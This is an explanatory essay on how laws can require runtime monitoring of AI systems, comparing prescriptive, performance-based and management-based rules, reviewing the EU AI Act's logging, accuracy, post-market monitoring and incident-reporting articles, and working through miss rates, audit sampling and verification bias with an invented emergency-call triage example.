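# Writing AI monitoring rules as statistical obligations rather than prescribed techniques

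## Runtime monitoring and three ways to regulate it

Runtime monitoring means checking an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system is in use. The monitor, which does the checking and raises alerts, can be a person, a simple program or another AI model that reads what the system writes. An alert can trigger an automatic safeguard or a human review. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests advanced models), distinguishes monitoring from auditing a model before release and from investigating an incident afterwards. Many monitoring techniques are new, and according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), how well they work and where they fail are still poorly understood.

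Lawmakers have started to make monitoring compulsory, most prominently in the European Union's AI Act. A monitoring law can name the technique that firms must run, set a result and leave the technique open, or order firms to plan and review their own controls. A statistical monitoring obligation is one form of the second option. It requires firms to measure a stated quantity to a stated precision, by any adequate method, and to act when that quantity crosses a stated limit.

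### An emergency-call system

In an invented example, an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank 20,000 emergency calls a month by urgency. The developer declares that the system ranks 1% of calls too low, so 200 callers a month may wait behind people who are less ill. A monitor flags 5% of the rankings as doubtful, and human dispatchers review those 1,000 calls a month.

None of these figures measures how well the monitor detects errors. To measure that, the service needs ground truth, the correct answer to compare each ranking with. For an emergency call, this usually comes late, when the crew reaches the patient or a clinician listens to the recording. The service can then calculate the miss rate (the share of real errors that the monitor fails to flag) and the false alarm rate (the share of correct outputs that it flags).

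If only the calls ranked too low count as errors, and the 1,000 flagged calls include all 200 of them, the miss rate is zero and the false alarm rate is 800 out of 19,800, or about 4%. If the flagged calls include none of the errors, the miss rate is 100% and the false alarm rate is about 5%. The dispatchers' workload is the same in both cases. An inspector who only counts alerts, or confirms that the monitor is switched on, could not tell a monitor that catches every error from one that catches none. Somebody has to check calls that the monitor did not flag, usually through an audit sample, which is a random sample of cases, including unflagged ones, that reviewers examine to establish ground truth.

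### The three kinds of rule

A prescriptive rule names the technique or equipment. For the ambulance service it might read:

> The operator shall run a second AI model that reads the ranking system's written reasoning on every call and refers any call with doubtful reasoning to a human dispatcher.

A performance-based rule states a result and leaves the means open:

> In every quarter, the monitor shall flag at least 80% of the calls that the system ranks too low.

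(The 80% is a placeholder. At the declared error rate it would let 40 badly ranked calls a month slip through, which a real drafter might well find intolerable.)

A management-based rule requires the firm to plan, document and review its own controls:

> The operator shall identify the ways the system could misrank calls, adopt controls against them, test those controls every year, revise any that fail, and record each step.

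The most careful classification of such rules comes from outside AI. The US agency that regulates pipeline safety asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to compare prescriptive and performance-based safety rules. The resulting report was *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The committee that wrote it found the usual labels so muddled that it replaced them. The report's second chapter, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, classifies rules by whether they mandate means or ends, and by whether they target one contributor to the harm (micro) or the harm as a whole (macro). The examples below are the committee's.

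| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Install a particular type of valve (prescriptive) | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a certain level (performance-based) |
| Macro | Set up and run a safety management programme (management-based) | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards (general duty) |

The general duty in the last cell works mainly through liability after an accident. The ambulance service, for example, would have to pay when a misranked caller comes to harm. The committee doubted that liability alone is enough where the harm can be catastrophic, because firms may not believe they will have an accident, and bankruptcy limits how much they can lose.

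Regulators often call management-based rules "performance-based", as the pipeline agency did with its own. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who sat on the committee, and Thomas Menzies, who directed its staff, objected to this usage in The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017). The confusion probably arises because both kinds of rule give firms latitude, but a management-based rule doesn't require firms to reach a particular result. An ambulance service with a thorough plan, complete records and a monitor that misses half the errors might comply with the management sentence above, but it would breach the performance sentence.

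A statistical monitoring obligation falls in more than one column of the table because it combines means and ends. It limits the measured quantity, which is an end, and requires the firm to measure that quantity and act on the measurement, which are means the firm cannot replace with others. Such mixtures are common. The committee gives the example of a rule that workers wear protective equipment (means) that has passed a test for fire resistance (ends).

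### When each kind works

The National Academies committee declined to rank the four types. Its closing chapter, *Summary Assessment*, says that claims about their merits are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking. The committee instead offers conditions drawn from earlier scholarship and from case studies of pipelines and offshore oil in four countries. These conditions are informed judgement, and nobody has tested them on AI.

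One condition is whether anyone can measure the result, and American pipeline rules show that the answer can differ within a single industry. External corrosion of steel pipe has a well-understood cause, and running a low-voltage current through the metal works against it nearly everywhere, so the regulator requires that remedy. Bursting under pressure depends on the steel, the wall thickness and the method of manufacture. Engineers can calculate a safe maximum pressure from these, so the regulator sets the maximum by formula and lets the designer choose the pipe. Damage from other people's digging depends on what lies near each stretch of pipeline. The regulator requires operators to use a call-before-you-dig service and also to write their own damage prevention programme.

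A measurable quantity also has to be connected to the harm. The National Academies committee warned of the "streetlight effect", the tendency to measure what is easy to measure instead of what matters. The ambulance regulator could easily make this mistake by tracking alerts per month and hours of uptime. Both are simple to record, but the example shows that a count of alerts reveals little about the callers whom the monitor missed.

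The choice of rule also depends on how much firms differ. A prescribed technique suits an industry whose members run similar equipment in similar ways. Where they don't, a uniform technique will be useless or needlessly expensive for some of them, and a rule that sets required outcomes or governs management works better. Small firms may still prefer a prescribed technique. When the pipeline agency extended its management-based rules to local gas distribution, hundreds of small utilities came under them, and many complained that they lacked the engineers to build the required management system and preferred direct instructions. A rural ambulance service with one technician might prefer direct instructions for the same reason.

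The last condition is what the regulator can check. Prescriptive rules are easy to check. The American offshore regulator covered more than 2,000 facilities with about 125 inspectors, who used checklists to make over 20,000 inspections a year. Management-based rules need people who can judge whether a plan is sound, and Canada's energy regulator reported that auditing one operator's management systems could take nearly a year. For performance-based rules, the difficulty is deciding who collects the data and how an outsider can verify them. An ambulance regulator would need access to call recordings, someone who can sample them properly, and clinicians to review them.

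By these tests, the emergency-call system is a good candidate for a performance-based rule. It does one job, its most important error is easy to describe, the correct answer is eventually known, and 20,000 calls a month provide plenty of cases to count. Many AI systems meet these tests much less well.

### The case for management-based AI rules

In their 2025 article *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum mainly have the inconvenient systems in mind. By "guardrails" they mean fixed rules that either dictate how to build or use a system or set a mandatory level of performance. Their argument is therefore aimed at performance-based rules as well as prescriptive ones.

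A rule generalises, so it assumes a fairly stable class of products that cause known problems for known reasons. AI systems, the paper argues, break that assumption. They differ in design, training data and purpose, and they keep changing after release. Their harms differ too: a self-driving car can hit a pedestrian, a social media feed can push a teenager towards self-harm, and hiring software can favour men. Regulators also know less about the systems and their harms than developers do, so a fixed rule may not prevent the harm it was written for. If a regulator bans developers from using race as a variable, for example, the model can still learn to discriminate by using postal codes, and a crude enough ban may also stop developers from detecting the problem.

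Coglianese and Crum would instead require the firm to look for problems itself. The firm would document its system's purpose and possible failures, adopt procedures to guard against those failures, check whether the procedures work, and revise them, repeating a cycle that managers call "plan-do-check-act". Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the plans. They illustrate the benefit with the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the road at night. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not classify her consistently. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

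As evidence that management-based rules can work, Coglianese and Crum cite lower toxic air pollution in American states that required firms to plan for prevention, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to analyse their own hazards. Those results are encouraging, but they come from factories and food plants, and Coglianese and Crum say that success is never guaranteed. The argument from variety is persuasive for a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody could list in advance all the outputs worth counting, but it is much weaker for a system that only ranks emergency calls. Coglianese and Crum concede in a footnote that performance tests remain reasonable for AI with narrow, well-defined tasks, and that an AI-assisted braking system should presumably pass the same test as any other brakes.

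They also accept that a regulator can add targeted rules to a management-based one, as the National Academies committee found safety regulators doing in practice. The combination seems natural for the ambulance service, because a limit on missed calls deals with a known error, while a duty to plan and review covers failures that nobody has thought of yet.

### Why a named technique dates, and why an open rule can fail

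The National Academies committee wrote that where technology changes fast, rules that name a technique may become unsuitable or outdated, or block something better. The technique works because of some feature of the systems that existed when the drafter wrote the rule. Developers then change the systems, but the rule stays the same until the regulator amends it, which may take a long time.

The prescriptive sentence for the ambulance service relies on such a feature, since it assumes that the ranking system writes down its reasoning. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a later version of the ranking system did so too, the second model would have little to read. The ambulance service would keep paying for it and inspectors would keep recording compliance, even as the miss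 rate rose. Under the performance sentence, a miss rate above 20% would put the service in breach, and it would have to find a method that worked.

In 2016 the American offshore drilling regulator required a result without prescribing a technique. The steel casing of a well has to sit in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it. Industry standards recommend a particular bow-shaped device for this. The regulator required adequate centring but left the device optional, because engineers were developing other methods.

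A numerical rule can still become outdated if the number describes how developers build the system. The EU AI Act, for example, uses the amount of computation used in training to identify the general-purpose models that pose the most serious risks. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) warn in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that this may quickly become a poor proxy as developers make smaller models more capable. A limit on missed emergency calls should stay useful for longer because it refers to the harm itself.

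People who want the rule to name techniques have a serious worry that an open rule may be too vague to follow or enforce. New Zealand tried flexible, performance-based building standards, and enforcement failed because the standards were so vague that officials could not establish whether a building met them. Meyers and colleagues, who favour broad principles in AI law, accept that such principles need further guidance and capable institutions if firms are to know what is required of them. If a rule said that the ambulance service "shall monitor the system effectively", the service could not tell what to buy, two inspectors could reach opposite verdicts on the same monitor, and a regulator who suspected a breach would struggle to prove it. Naming a technique would at least give everyone the same thing to look for.

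A figure removes much of this vagueness, but a carelessly chosen figure can in effect prescribe a technique. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut its limit on one exhaust pollutant by nearly 90% in 2007, most engine makers had to fit catalytic converters because nothing else then available would meet the limit. A figure also leaves some things for a firm and an inspector to dispute. The 80% sentence does not specify who decides that a call was ranked too low, how many calls the reviewers must go through, whether the service or the regulator has to prove the result, or what the service must do in a quarter when the monitor catches 79%.

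## What the EU AI Act requires and what it leaves open

The EU AI Act contains no figure like the 80% and leaves most of those disputes open. Its monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III to the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, law enforcement or prioritizing ambulance dispatch. The emergency-call system falls under the last of these. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and some fall on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the developer is the provider and the ambulance service is the deployer.

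The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. It postponed most of the high-risk rules, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also changed what the European Commission must publish about monitoring plans. Five articles of the Act deal with monitoring:

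| Article | Duty holder | What they must do or show | What the text fixes | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(1)–(2), logs | Provider | The system can record events relevant to three purposes | Neither contents nor format | Mixed: logging is compulsory, its contents depend on the purposes |
| 12(3), logs for remote biometric identification | Provider | The logs hold four listed items | Minimum contents | Prescriptive |
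| 15, accuracy | Provider | "Appropriate" accuracy throughout the system's life, with declared metrics | Neither level nor metric | Performance-based, without a figure |
| 26(5), monitoring in use | Deployer | Monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, inform others | Neither metric nor threshold | Closest to management-based |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data under a documented plan | Neither metric, sample nor method | Management-based |
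| 73, serious incidents | Provider | Report and investigate each incident | Deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days | Prescriptive |

### Logs

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives three purposes for the logs: identifying situations that may lead to a risk or a "substantial modification", supporting the provider's monitoring under Article 72, and supporting the deployer's monitoring under Article 26(5). A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. Other articles set how long the logs must be kept.

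A provider can't replace logging with another technique, but it has to decide which events are relevant. This requirement should remain fairly useful as systems change. If a later version of the ranking system stopped writing down its reasoning, the provider would have to log whatever else served the three purposes. The drawback is that two honest providers could interpret "relevant" very differently. One might record only a time and a ranking for each call, while another might also record the transcript, the software version and any correction by a dispatcher.

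Neither log would contain ground truth, because what the crew finds at the patient's side is not an event inside the system. So a log could probably satisfy Article 12, but nobody could use it to calculate a miss rate without linking each entry to what happened later.

Article 12(3) sets much more specific requirements for remote biometric identification, such as searching a police database for faces from a crowd. The logs must record at least four things, which an inspector could check for in minutes: when each use started and ended, the reference database searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the results.

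But the list includes input data only for searches that produced a match. A reviewer could use such a log to find people the system matched wrongly, but not people it should have matched and didn't, because their images need not be in the log. A provider may log more, and the general duty may well require it to, but a provider that logged only the listed items could not measure how often its system missed a match.

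### Accuracy

Article 15 comes closest to a performance-based rule. As published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15* requires providers to design high-risk systems that achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set a level. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and technical standards should eventually define "appropriate" more precisely, but they are late.

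The declaration is useful because it gives a regulator a number to compare with the system's measured performance. If a review found that the emergency-call system ranked 3% of calls too low instead of the declared 1%, a regulator could argue that the system no longer performed consistently. The developer might reply that the sample was small, that the winter was unusual, or that the reviewing clinicians were stricter than those who tested the system before release. Article 15 has no rule for settling this dispute. It also doesn't stop a cautious developer from declaring 5% and meeting that comfortably, unless the regulator can show that 5% was never appropriate.

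The declared figure describes the ranking system, not the monitor. None of the five articles specifies what share of errors a monitor must catch.

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, a study for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, object to the word "accuracy". They ran 15 semi-structured interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. They chose a varied group from small and large companies, providers and deployers, civil society organisations, and sectors from banking to healthcare. Two researchers analysed the transcripts and drew the categories from the material.

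Interviews like these can show what kinds of problems exist, but not how common they are. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks, which may have biased the sample towards companies with complaints. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that their policy proposals also draw on their own judgement.

The objection to accuracy doesn't depend on the interviews, though. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right, and it is misleading when errors are rare or when some errors are much worse than others. If 1% of patients are ill, a diagnostic system that declares every patient healthy is 99% accurate but misses everyone who is ill. A fraud detector that never reports fraud has the same problem when few transactions are fraudulent.

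Measured by accuracy, a useless monitor would also beat a useful one on the emergency calls. A monitor that never raised an alert would be right about 19,800 of the 20,000 calls, or 99%. A monitor that flagged 1,000 calls, including all 200 that the system had ranked too low, would be wrong about the other 800 and so only 96% accurate.

Hacker and colleagues would require "appropriate performance", measured with metrics that suit the context, in both Article 15 and the annex on technical documentation. For medical diagnosis, they want metrics that show how many real cases a system finds and how many false alarms it avoids. They are right about the metric, although the existing wording is less rigid than their criticism suggests. Article 15 lets the provider choose the "relevant accuracy metrics", so a provider can already declare the share of serious cases its system misses. Their proposal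 would make a bare accuracy figure harder to defend, but it would not specify how well a system must perform, because it keeps the word "appropriate". The 2026 amendments to the Act kept the word "accuracy".

### What the deployer has to watch

Article 26(5) requires the ambulance service to monitor the system in operation, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and inform others. The 2024 text ties this monitoring to the provider's instructions for use, so the provider has considerable influence over a duty the law leaves open. The instructions could specify a method and sample size, such as having clinicians re-rank 500 random calls every month, or they could require only that the service "remain attentive".

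The threshold for suspending the system is just as loose. Hacker and colleagues explain that the Act's concept of risk comes from EU market surveillance law, where a risk has to exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. Most people would presumably agree that a system ranking 30% of calls too low has crossed that threshold, but at 2% or 3% the service would have to guess whether it had.

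Hacker and colleagues propose removing the duties to monitor and suspend wherever they merely repeat tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful harm. They would keep the specific duties to inform others, as a warning mechanism. They argue that tort law already requires anyone who uses a potentially harmful product to take reasonable precautions, that this requirement covers all AI systems, and that there are decades of case law on it. They cite a 2013 German judgment that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. They also report that Article 26 frightens customers. One AI provider said it had to ease people's fear, and an industrial company with more than 4,000 applications dreaded the paperwork.

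This looks like a bad trade for the emergency-call system. By the study's own account, tort law has no public enforcement apparatus, so an injured caller would first have to suspect that software had ranked the call too low, and then prove it. The National Academies committee had similar doubts about relying on liability alone. The developer also depends on the service for ground truth, and under Article 72 deployers "may" provide such data but are not obliged to. If the service no longer had to monitor anything, the developer might have little to analyse.

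### The provider's plan, and the template that stopped binding

Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logs and accuracy. Where relevant, the analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, and it must follow a written plan included in the technical documentation.

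Article 72 is a management-based rule with the usual weakness of such rules. It requires regular checks, but neither it nor the rest of the Act sets a pass mark. If the share of calls ranked too low rose gradually from 1% to 3% and the developer recorded each increase, any breach would probably be of Article 15, which requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

Article 72(3) of the original Act required the Commission to adopt an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the detail of a law, by 2 February 2026. It had to include a template for the monitoring plan and a list of elements that every plan must contain. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this requirement, and the deadline passed while Parliament and Council were still negotiating. Under the new wording, the plan is still compulsory, but the Commission must instead issue guidance, including a template,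 by 2 September 2027. The *Article 72* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording side by side.

The European Union calls the template voluntary in the recitals (the explanatory part of the amending regulation) and argues that providers gain flexibility to tailor monitoring to their organisation. This is a real benefit, because a single form would have had to serve products as different as hiring software and medical scanners. The Commission can also revise guidance more easily than an implementing act, which needs a formal procedure.

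The main drawback of not having a binding list is weaker enforcement. With one, an inspector could have established a breach by showing that a plan lacked a listed element, without judging the quality of the monitoring. Authorities could also have compared providers' plans more easily. Now a provider can depart from the template and argue that its own plan is proportionate. The amended paragraph also doesn't guarantee that a provider who follows the template has complied.

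The loss of the binding template may hurt small firms most. Writing before the change, Hacker and colleagues describe the template and the list as broadly welcome because they turn abstract duties into something a start-up can use. A medical software manufacturer told them it didn't know how it would eventually be audited. They wondered whether the implementing act would respect proportionality and considered six months too short for providers to prepare their plans, but they did not ask lawmakers to make the template voluntary. Providers of Annex III systems are also worse off on timing. The old schedule left six months between the template and the start of the duty, while the new one leaves three months between the guidance and the rest of the high-risk rules, if the Commission publishes the guidance on time.

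The list of elements was probably the more valuable half for anyone who wants statistical obligations. It could have required every plan to name the quantity measured, the way of sampling cases and the level at which the provider acts, while letting the provider choose all three. Nobody knows whether the Commission would have written it that way. The Commission can still recommend these elements in its guidance, but providers can legally ignore them if their plans otherwise satisfy Article 72.

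The amendment also left unclear wording in paragraph 4. That paragraph lets makers of regulated products that already have a monitoring plan under other EU law add the AI elements to it, and certain financial institutions may do the same. This addresses a complaint from the interviews, where the bank N26 put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and German bank rules at about 90%. But the paragraph still requires these providers to do so "using the template", which implies that the template is compulsory, though given the recital it probably isn't.

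### Serious incidents

Only Article 73 sets specific numbers, and they are all time limits. The provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

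The European Commission's *Article 73* page sets out the deadlines for reporting incidents. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

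An inspector can easily check whether a report arrived on day 9 or day 12, but it is much harder to establish whether the provider should have noticed the incident. If a caller dies after waiting behind people who were less ill, the ten days for reporting start only when somebody becomes aware of the incident. The crew may record only a cardiac arrest, and without an audit sample, nobody may ever connect the death with the ranking. A provider that monitors badly will therefore tend to report fewer incidents than one that monitors well, and an authority that counts reports could easily mistake it for the safer one.

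A rising error rate doesn't trigger Article 73 either, unless it leads to one of the listed harms. The share of calls ranked too low could double without anyone having to report it. Incident reporting is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on a measured rate, although it does cover single disasters that would barely change the rate.

Companies also worry about duplicate reporting. SAP, the software company, told Hacker and colleagues that firms would often report the same incident under the AI Act and under data and cybersecurity laws. Article 73 reduces this overlap by requiring providers of medical devices, and Annex III providers with equivalent reporting duties under other laws, to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. The Commission was due to issue guidance on reporting by August 2025. It published a draft that September, but the final version had still not appeared by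 summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### When the duties start

Articles 12, 15 and 26 wait until December 2027 or August 2028. The European Union explains the delay by the late arrival of standards and of national authorities. (AI in machinery has left the Act's direct regime almost entirely. The Commission must write matching requirements, including ones on monitoring and incidents, into machinery law by 2 August 2028.)

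On the text of the amended Article 113, Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces that text, which sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 15 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, and no exception mentions them.

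The *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* page from Digital Policy Alert, a digital legislation tracker, gives the same date. It adds that the amendment brought the duty forward for AI in regulated products. A change in wording explains why a law that postpones other obligations had this effect. The original text, on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page, delayed the rule that makes such products high-risk "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027. The new exception omits that phrase, so the delay no longer covers Chapter IX.

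Article 72 can require almost nothing in practice yet, because the provisions it depends on don't apply. Article 6 (Chapter III, Section 1), which determines what counts as high-risk, is on hold except for a paragraph about guidelines. The requirements that the monitoring is supposed to check, in Section 2, don't apply yet either, nor does the duty to draw up the technical documentation that should contain the monitoring plan.

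Under Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system that reached the market before Chapter III's date of application only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exempts every high-risk system on sale today until such a change.

At most, Article 72 could now require a provider that expects its system to count as high-risk to set up and document some collection of performance data. It would be hard to fine a provider for failing to do so. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also omits high-risk duties from its list of rules that authorities enforce from August 2026. The recitals explain only the postponement of Chapter III and don't mention Chapter IX, so Chapter IX's earlier date may be an oversight. A sensible developer would start collecting data anyway, because it will need a baseline to show later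 that its system performs consistently.

For the emergency-call system, the exemption for older designs could matter more than any of these dates. If the developer first sells the system in spring 2027, it can keep selling the same design in 2028 without new obligations. A significant redesign would end the exemption. Without such a redesign, if the system is intended for a public authority, as many ambulance services are, the developer and the service have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

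## Choosing the quantity the rule will bind

The AI Act's monitoring articles contain no numbers except deadlines, so a drafter who wants to limit errors must first decide what to count. The rule could set a requirement for how often the AI system is wrong, how well the monitor detects those errors, or how often people are harmed. Each measure needs different data, and a firm can improve any of them without making anyone safer.

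### Three candidates

Suppose that the ambulance service somehow knew the correct ranking of every call in one month, and that only calls ranked too low count as errors. The 20,000 calls would fall into four groups:

| | Ranked too low | Not ranked too low |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 caught errors | 880 false alarms |
| Not flagged | 80 missed errors | 18,920 |

The candidate quantities are then:

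- Error rate = (caught errors + missed errors) ÷ all calls = 200 ÷ 20,000 = 1%
- Miss rate = missed errors ÷ (caught errors + missed errors) = 80 ÷ 200 = 40%, which needs a companion, the false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all calls not ranked too low = 880 ÷ 19,800 = 4.4%
- Harm rate = callers harmed by a wrong ranking ÷ all calls

The error rate measures only the ranking system, and the service can estimate it by reviewing a random sample of all calls. If the rate counts only calls ranked too low, the developer could reduce it to zero by ranking every call as most urgent, which would make the ranking useless. Counting calls ranked too high as a second kind of error prevents this. The developer could also lower the rate by including easy cases, such as routine bookings for patient transport.

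The miss rate measures the monitor's performance. A rule that limits misses also needs to limit false alarms, because a monitor that flags every call has a miss rate of zero but gives dispatchers more work than they can handle.

A less obvious problem is that the miss rate is a share of the system's errors, so it falls when the system makes more errors of a kind the monitor catches. Suppose an update added 200 blatant errors a month and the monitor caught them all. The miss rate would fall from 40% to 20%, which would satisfy the 80% sentence in the first section. The monitor would still miss 80 badly ranked calls a month, and the dispatchers would have 200 more to correct. An update that removed blatant errors would raise the miss rate.

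A drafter can avoid this by having the rule bind missed errors as a share of all calls. This share is the error rate multiplied by the miss rate, or 1% × 40% = 0.4%, which is 40 missed errors per 10,000 calls. The bad update would leave that figure unchanged. But the figure doesn't show whether the ranking system or the monitor is at fault, so the regulator would still want the separate rates.

The harm rate is closest to what the public cares about, but it is the hardest to measure. The service would need to know what happened to each patient, and someone would have to judge whether a faster ambulance would have changed the outcome. The rate might also fall for reasons unrelated to the monitor, such as the service buying more ambulances. It would appear to fall if the service stopped following patients after handing them to a hospital.

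Searching medical records with software wouldn't solve this. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used an AI model to find documented pregnancies and fetal harm in police crash reports. It warns that when about one record in a thousand is a true case, false positives outnumber true cases unless the classifier is nearly perfect. If 20 callers a month came to harm, software that wrongly flagged 1% of the other records would return about 200 false cases. For a single ambulance service, harm is probably more useful as a check on the other figures than as the quantity the rule binds.

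### Why the rule needs an audit sample

In reality, the service doesn't know the correct ranking of every call. Its dispatchers review the 1,000 flagged calls and find 120 errors, so 12% of the alerts were justified. The service can't tell from the alerts how many errors the monitor missed, so a rule that binds the miss rate has to require an audit sample that includes unflagged calls.

Suppose reviewers examine a random 1,900 of the 19,000 unflagged calls and find 8 errors. They looked at one call in ten, so they estimate 80 missed errors in total. The estimated miss rate is 80 ÷ (120 + 80), or 40%.

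A careless firm would instead pool all the calls it reviewed, count 8 missed errors out of 128, and report a miss rate of 6%. That rate is too low because the firm reviewed every flagged call but only a tenth of the others. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical cancer screening programme in which 75 of 100 patients with abnormal scans have a biopsy, but only 40 of 400 with normal scans do. The scan appears to find 91% of cancers when only biopsied patients are counted, but 57% after correction.

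*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) examines how to validate software that finds medical conditions in electronic health records. As in the emergency-call audit, reviewers check every flagged case and a random sample of the rest. Across 162 simulated scenarios, the pooled calculation overstated the share of true cases found by 12.9 percentage points on average.

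### How precise the estimate is

Eight errors is a small number, and another sample of 1,900 might have contained five or twelve. Under the formula that Tang and colleagues use, the standard error of the number of missed errors (its typical chance variation) is

N × √[(1 − m/N) × p(1 − p) ÷ (m − 1)]

where N is the number of unflagged calls, m the number sampled, and p the share of errors in the sample. With N = 19,000, m = 1,900 and p = 8/1,900, the result is about 27. That gives a 95% interval for the miss rate of 26% to 56%. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples.) The formula is an approximation, and a method based on the exact probabilities of small counts gives a slightly wider interval, roughly 22% to 57%.

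Even if the reviewers had found no errors among the 1,900 calls, the other unflagged calls could still contain up to 34 errors, by the exact method that Tang and colleagues give for this case. The miss rate could then be as high as 22%, so a single month's audit of this size could never show that the monitor catches 80% of errors.

The obvious remedy is a larger sample. The service can also sample more heavily where it expects errors, provided it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose the monitor gives every call a suspicion score, and the most suspicious fifth of the unflagged calls contains 60 of the 80 missed errors. The service could take half its sample from that fifth and half from the rest. Each reviewed call would then represent 4 unflagged calls in the first group and 16 in the second. The intervals below use the approximate formula and assume that the true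 rates stay the same.

| Sample of unflagged calls | Calls reviewed | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one month | 1,900 | 26% to 56% |
| Half from the riskiest fifth, one month | 1,900 | 28% to 53% |
| Random, three months together | 5,700 | 31% to 49% |
| Random, one month | 10,000 | 35% to 45% |

The service would have to review more than half of all unflagged calls to know the monthly miss rate to within five percentage points. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes this problem with an AI monitor, in measuring how well an automated scanner finds violations in transcripts of AI agents at work. The researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. They struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, so their estimates had wide intervals.

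The evidence on weighted sampling is mixed. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tests it on six datasets. On one, from a proprietary model with an error rate of 0.44%, random sampling would have needed about 6.3 times as many reviews to match the precision the paper's method achieved with 500. On a credit dataset the ratio was only 1.4, and on a small cancer dataset a simpler form of weighting did slightly worse than random sampling.

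Tang and colleagues found much less benefit. In their simulations, weighting narrowed the intervals by about 4% on average even when risk scores were informative, and on real patient records it did not consistently help. The results may differ because Marsigli and Lopez de Haro estimated the error rate of a whole system, whereas Tang and colleagues estimated what a detector had missed. Once a detector has flagged the most suspicious cases, its scores are probably less useful for finding the remaining errors. A rule should permit weighted samples without assuming that they will make audits cheap.

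### Estimating performance with few reviewed cases

Human review is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each reviewed case. One approach, prediction-powered inference, uses a second AI model to judge every case and a small human-reviewed sample to correct the resulting estimate. Suppose the AI reviewer labels 300 of the 19,000 unflagged calls as errors. Among the 1,900 calls that clinicians also reviewed, it labels 30 as errors, while the clinicians find 8. It has overcounted by 22 in a tenth of the calls, or by about 220 in all, so the corrected estimate is 80. The corrected estimate is right on average however inaccurate the AI reviewer is, but a more accurate reviewer makes it more precise.

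*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models in use. At each step, the monitor received one case with a known correct answer and 15 without. In an image-recognition test, the researchers gradually added noise until the model's error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a method using only the cases with known answers raised it at about step 800. A third method, which used no correct answers, never raised it. The improvement over human review alone is modest, and it can disappear when very few cases are reviewed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that the correction can then do worse than the human reviews alone, and sets a minimum of 15 reviewed cases.

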